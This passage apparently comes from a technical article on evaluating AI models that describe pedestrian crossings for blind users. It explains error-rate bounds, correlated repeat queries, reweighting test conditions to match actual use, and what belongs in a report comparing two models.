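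"Any critical error means failure" works for a single translation because someone can correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. If the same rule were applied to a model, more testing would make the model more likely to fail. A model that makes one critical error in 1,000 descriptions has a 90% chance of getting through 100 descriptions without one, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. Limiting the rate of critical errors avoids this problem. Refusals should also be limited, since a model that never answers makes no false statements.

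The grade of the worst error also depends on the size of the test. A more useful worst-case measure is the highest rate of severe errors in any condition that users encounter. Suppose a model falsely reports a "walk" signal in 0.1% of descriptions by day and 5% at night. If 90% of the test photographs were taken by day and the rest at night, the average is 0.59%, which greatly understates the risk to someone walking at night. Each condition needs enough photographs, because when there are many small groups, one is likely to look bad by chance.

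For street descriptions, evaluators should apply an error limit first. They can then compare the separate error rates of the models that pass, and use a weighted sum only if those rates aren't enough to choose between them.

### When a test finds no severe error

X made no severe error in 100 descriptions, but that doesn't show it never makes one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

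$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound for X is 3%. Even after 300 trials without a severe error, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Someone who asks for a description at four crossings a day makes 1,460 requests a year, so a model with 300 clean trials could give them about 15 severe errors a year. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 4,400 clean trials.

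The comparison between X and Y is just as uncertain. Y's single severe error is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If both models really made severe errors in 1% of descriptions, then in about 27% of such tests one model would make none and the other exactly one. The evidence that X is safer is therefore very weak.

The bound applies only to trials in which the error could have happened. A model can report a false "walk" only when the signal shows "stop". If only 100 of the 300 photographs show a "stop" signal, a test with no false "walk" errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to 3% on those signals.

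The trials also have to be independent. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) warn that translation errors are neither independent nor evenly spread, because some errors trigger others. Photographs can be related too, as when ten pictures of the same crossing share its signal, its background and perhaps its glare.

Repeating a question about one image creates the strongest dependence. It shows how much a model's answers vary, as in the chair study that asked each question 100 times, but it says little about other images. If each of *m* images gets *k* queries, and the results for the same image have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth roughly

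$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Ten queries about each of 30 images make 300 queries. If the model always gives the same answer to the same image, ρ is 1 and they are worth only 30 trials, so a clean result allows a rate of about 10%. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 55 trials, and the bound is 5.5%. Testers who can afford 300 queries should therefore spend most of them on new images, and keep some repeats to find photographs that only occasionally produce a false "walk".

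### Matching the test to actual use

Testers may include many difficult photographs to find enough rare errors to study. The overall error rate is then higher than it would be in daily use. Fuzzing is an extreme case because it searches for alterations that make models fail. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the most effective fuzzing method raised the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that contained hallucinations from 32% to 51%. Fuzzing is useful for finding weaknesses, but the higher figure doesn't estimate how often users would encounter them.

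Testers can correct for a deliberate surplus of difficult photographs by calculating the error rate in each condition and weighting it by that condition's share of actual use:

$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_{\text{conditions}} \text{share of use} \times \text{error rate}$$

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 photographs of pedestrian signals, 500 clear and 500 with glare. It falsely reports "walk" for 1 of the clear photographs and 20 of those with glare, so the raw error rate is 2.1%. For a user who meets glare in 5% of photographs, the rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.39%. For a user who walks towards the setting sun every evening and meets glare in 40% of photographs, it is 1.72%.

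The mix of questions can also change which model has the lower error rate. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 hallucinated in 25.98% of its answers and GPT-5.1 in 25.84%. But on questions that models should decline to answer, the rates were 68.5% for GPT-5 and 82.0% for GPT-5.1. These questions make up about 9% of the test. If they made up 30% of actual use, the overall rates would be about 36% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-5.1.

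The shares of use can come from diary studies or from app records collected with users' consent. However, reweighting can't show how a model performs in conditions the test leaves out, such as at night. If the test contains only five photographs taken at night, giving them a large weight makes the result depend heavily on those five.

### What a report of results should contain

Readers should be able to recalculate the verdict with different weights, which a single score from a judge model doesn't allow. In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), judges started from 100 and had to deduct more for major errors than for minor ones, but the instructions didn't specify how much. The researchers therefore also calculated a score from the severity labels, using fixed weights of 0, 1 and 5.

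A report on X and Y could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumed user and task | a blind pedestrian with a cane, deciding whether to cross; no audible signal |
| Test images | 100 photographs of 100 crossings, one query each; number taken at night or with glare; number showing "stop" |
| Anchors | minor: wrong awning colour; severe: false "walk" |
| Counts per grade | X: 20 minor, 0 severe; Y: 5 minor, 1 severe |
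| Omissions and refusals | graded omissions included in the counts; refusals listed separately |
| Graders | who they were, and how often they agreed on each grade |
| Weights | minor 1, severe 25, chosen by the evaluators |
| Sensitivity check | Y wins if a severe error counts less than 15, X if it counts more |
| Intervals for severe errors | X: 0% to 3%; Y: 0.03% to 5.4% |

The sensitivity check should cover the error rates as well as the weights. The turning point of 15 assumes that X never makes a severe error and that Y makes one in every 100 descriptions. If Y's true rate were 5%, the turning point would be 3, and if it were 0.1%, 150. With only one severe error in the data, the evaluators should report that the test can't reliably rank the two models, and test more crossings before recommending either.
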